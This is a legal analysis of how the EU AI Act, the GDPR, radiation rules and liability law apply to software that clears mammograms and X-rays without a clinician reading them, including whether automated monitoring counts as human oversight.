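The EU AI Act's transparency and logging duties leave details open. Article 13 requires information that helps explain the output only "where applicable", and that information goes to the hospital, not the patient. Article 12 does not specifically require logs to include the score, the threshold or the software version. Under Article 26, a hospital must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law requires longer. Interval cancers can take two or three years to appear, so a hospital that kept logs for only six months could delete the record before it learned that screening had missed a cancer.

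The duties have not started either. They were due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but the Omnibus that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 August 2028. Products already on sale by then are exempt unless the manufacturer later makes significant design changes. Vara announced its certificate in September 2026, so its current product could remain outside Articles 12 to 14 for years, and hospitals that use it could remain outside Article 26. A major new version would bring the product and the hospitals using it under the Act.

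In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a different annex list in the Act, to which these articles do not apply directly. If lawmakers adopt the proposal, equivalent duties would have to come through device law.

### Whether monitoring counts as human oversight

Vara claims that its monitoring system, ATMON, provides the human oversight required by Article 14 of the EU AI Act. The product's certificate does not show whether this is true, because the notified body assessed the product under the Medical Device Regulation. The claim has to be checked against Article 14, which lists what overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

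| What Article 14 says overseers must be able to do | What site-level monitoring provides |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and detect unexpected performance | Partly: it can detect changed equipment or scores, but not a small rise in misses |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Little, though the risk is smaller where nobody reads the result |
| Interpret the output correctly | Only for a site's overall figures |
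| Disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation | No, unless someone can open a cleared case and change its result |
| Interrupt the system | Yes, if a person can stop it as well as the software |

The best argument for Vara comes from another part of Article 14, which normally forbids acting on a match from remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, until two people have separately verified it. Lawmakers therefore knew how to require a human check of every result, but did not do so for medical devices. Article 14 also lets the form of oversight depend on the system's risk, autonomy and context, which could allow software that works alone.

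That argument shows that rule-out can comply with Article 14, but not that ATMON is enough to make it comply. The article requires oversight by natural persons, so monitoring by another program does not satisfy it. ATMON's alerts to radiologists help, but a radiologist who learns only that a site's scores have shifted cannot reverse an individual woman's mammogram result.

A programme could fill much of this gap by naming a clinician who can stop the software, sending women with symptoms to a radiologist, and letting staff reopen any cleared case before the letter goes out. Vara's claim would then be reasonable. No court has yet decided how much oversight of individual cases Article 14 requires.

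### The right to an explanation mostly misses medical devices

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to clear and meaningful explanations of decisions that significantly affect them, but only if the decisions are based on systems listed in Annex III of the Act. Mammography software is high-risk under a different provision, the one for regulated products, so Article 86 does not give a woman the right to know why software reported her mammogram as normal.

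Annex III includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". A patient whom software placed low in an emergency department's queue could therefore have a right to an explanation if she believed the decision had harmed her. Software that reorders head CT scans is harder to classify because it sorts images for a radiologist, not patients for treatment. That difference may be slight for a patient with a brain bleed, and a court would have to decide whether the software counts as patient triage.

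Under the AI Act, only users of Annex III systems must tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them, so a screening programme that uses rule-out has no such duty. The high-risk duties for Annex III systems start on 2 December 2027.

### Solely automated decisions under the GDPR

Data protection law may add further requirements, because Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The GDPR has applied since May 2018, and Article 22 binds the organisation responsible for the data, usually the hospital or screening programme.

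Under rule-out, the result is clearly automated, but it is less clear whether it has a significant effect. A programme could argue that a woman with a normal result waits for her next invitation, as she would have done if a radiologist had read the images. But the result also means that nobody will investigate further, which could delay treatment if she has cancer. European data protection authorities cite decisions that affect access to health services as an example of a significant effect, so a programme would be unwise to assume that Article 22 does not apply.

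If it does apply, health data bring stricter conditions. The programme needs each woman's explicit consent, or a law that allows the processing for reasons of substantial public interest and protects her rights. If the programme relies on consent, she can also ask for a person to intervene, and having a radiologist read her mammogram could meet that request.

The GDPR also entitles her to meaningful information about the logic of such a decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that this means an intelligible explanation of how the system actually used the person's data, and that a complex formula is not enough. These rights protect poorly against misses, because a woman who does not suspect a mistake has no reason to ask.

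A decision can fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if a person signs it. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU Court of Justice held that a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on it. By the same reasoning, an AI's normal result would probably still count as an automated decision if a radiologist signed a batch of reports without opening the images.

The UK has relaxed its version of Article 22. Since February 2026, the strict limits have applied mainly to significant decisions that use sensitive data, such as health data. Rule-out uses health data, so the change does little to loosen the limits on it. The new text also defines a decision as solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement".

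### Who must evaluate an X-ray

The UK's radiation rules are a more direct obstacle to rule-out. The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017, in force in Great Britain since February 2018, require the employer, usually an NHS trust or private clinic, to ensure that someone records a clinical evaluation of every patient's exposure. Northern Ireland has equivalent regulations.

The person who carries out the evaluation needs adequate training and the employer's authorisation. Software cannot hold that authorisation because it is not a person. On the most natural reading, a UK hospital may use software to help a clinician evaluate an X-ray, but it may not treat the software's "normal" result as the evaluation.

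The evaluator does not have to be a radiologist. Trained radiographers report many X-rays, and some hospitals let the treating doctor evaluate certain types and record her findings in the notes. A hospital could therefore stop sending chest X-rays cleared by the software to radiologists and ask the requesting doctor to evaluate them. A clinician would still check each X-ray, but she may be less practised at reading them and would probably already know the software's result.

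The regulations also do not specify how carefully the evaluator must look, so a clinician who spends two seconds on an image has formally evaluated it. They cover only examinations that use ionising radiation, such as X-rays, mammograms and CT scans. They do not cover software that clears retinal photographs, MRI scans or tissue slides.

EU countries have a similar rule. Under the 2013 Euratom directive, each medical exposure must take place under the clinical responsibility of a doctor, dentist or other qualified health professional, and that responsibility includes evaluating the outcome. The directive leaves the details to national law, so a country might let radiologists fulfil this duty by supervising software, or require them to open each image. For anyone planning to use rule-out in a European programme, that decision may matter more than anything in the AI Act.

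### Rules on auditing cleared cases

None of these regimes clearly requires clinicians to read a random sample of the examinations that software has cleared.

| Rules | What they require | Audit of cases cleared unread |
|---|---|---|
| US cytology standard | Laboratories review at least 10% of the cases that staff interpreted as negative | Not clearly required for slides that only software cleared |
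| US mammography regulations | Clinics follow up positive results, and review earlier mammograms if they learn of a later cancer | Required only for women with a known cancer |
| US device law | Manufacturers report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions they learn about | Permitted, and FDA could order a study |
| EU device law | Manufacturers collect performance data after sale and report serious incidents | Permitted |
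| EU AI Act | Manufacturers and hospitals monitor the system in use | Permitted |
| UK and EU radiation rules | Employers or national authorities provide for clinical audit | Permitted |

Manufacturers have a duty to report incidents, but they cannot report a missed cancer that nobody has discovered. The US mammography rule works better because someone reviews the old images after a later diagnosis, but it applies only when the clinic hears about that diagnosis.

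Regulators could require an audit of cleared cases without new legislation. A notified body could refuse to certify a rule-out product unless the manufacturer's follow-up plan included readings of those cases. The FDA could make such an audit a condition of authorisation. But a manufacturer has no authority over a hospital's radiologists, so the hospital would have to agree to do the readings. National screening programmes are better placed to require them because they already set rules for participating clinics.

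### Who is liable when a cleared case was wrong

Suppose software clears a woman's mammogram and she learns a year later that she has breast cancer. In ordinary screening, a court would ask whether a competent reader would have reported the original images as normal. If no clinician opened them, she has to look for fault elsewhere. She might argue that the programme was wrong to let software clear scans without a clinician, that it set the threshold badly, or that it ignored a warning that a new scanner had changed the scores.

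*Penney v East Kent Health Authority* (1999), a cervical screening case, is a relevant precedent in English law. The Court of Appeal upheld the claims of three women who had developed cervical cancer after screeners reported their smears as negative. The court accepted that a screener should call a smear negative only if she was absolutely confident that it was. Rule-out software, by contrast, uses a threshold that allows a known rate of misses. A programme could argue that it chose a reasonable rate and that more women benefited, but a court might be reluctant to accept a lower standard for software than for a screener.

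The woman also has to prove that the mistake made a difference, which is often harder. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor had wrongly dismissed a man's lump as harmless, and the delay cut his chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected his claim because he would probably not have survived that long even with prompt treatment.

Under rule-out, a patient may also have to show that a radiologist would have seen the tumour. The Córdoba trial suggests that this could go either way, since a single reader would have found only about half of the known cancers that the software cleared.

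A patient harmed by medical AI could sue the manufacturer. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that a defect is likely. These rules should help patients harmed by opaque software.

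The directive applies only to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so it will not cover the current version of Vara's product unless a later change is substantial enough for it to count as a new product. In the UK, it is unclear whether the Consumer Protection Act 1987 treats standalone software as a product.

Even under the new directive, one missed cancer does not prove a defect. If a manufacturer states that its software misses one cancer in 20 and the software performs as stated, the product may be as safe as people are entitled to expect, and the programme may have acted reasonably. A woman could then suffer serious harm from a foreseeable error with nobody liable. A programme that expects such cases could set up a compensation fund before it starts, so that these women do not have to prove fault.

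In the United States, state law governs most of these claims, and the manufacturer's exposure to them depends partly on how FDA authorised the device. Products that went through full premarket approval, such as the cervical slide reader, have broad protection from state claims under the Supreme Court's decision in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008). Products that FDA cleared because they resembled an existing device generally lack that protection.

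Manufacturers often argue that their duty was to warn the physician, who then made her own decision. That defence is weak if the software issues results without a physician's review. The American Medical Association holds that developers of autonomous AI should accept liability for misdiagnosis and carry insurance for it.

A radiologist who signs a cleared report without opening the image takes a legal risk, because she would find it hard to persuade a court that a competent radiologist would sign a report on an image she had not seen. If a clinic needs her signature only to satisfy a payment rule, as at the Lithuanian clinic that uses ChestLink, she should insist that the report state who or what evaluated the X-ray.
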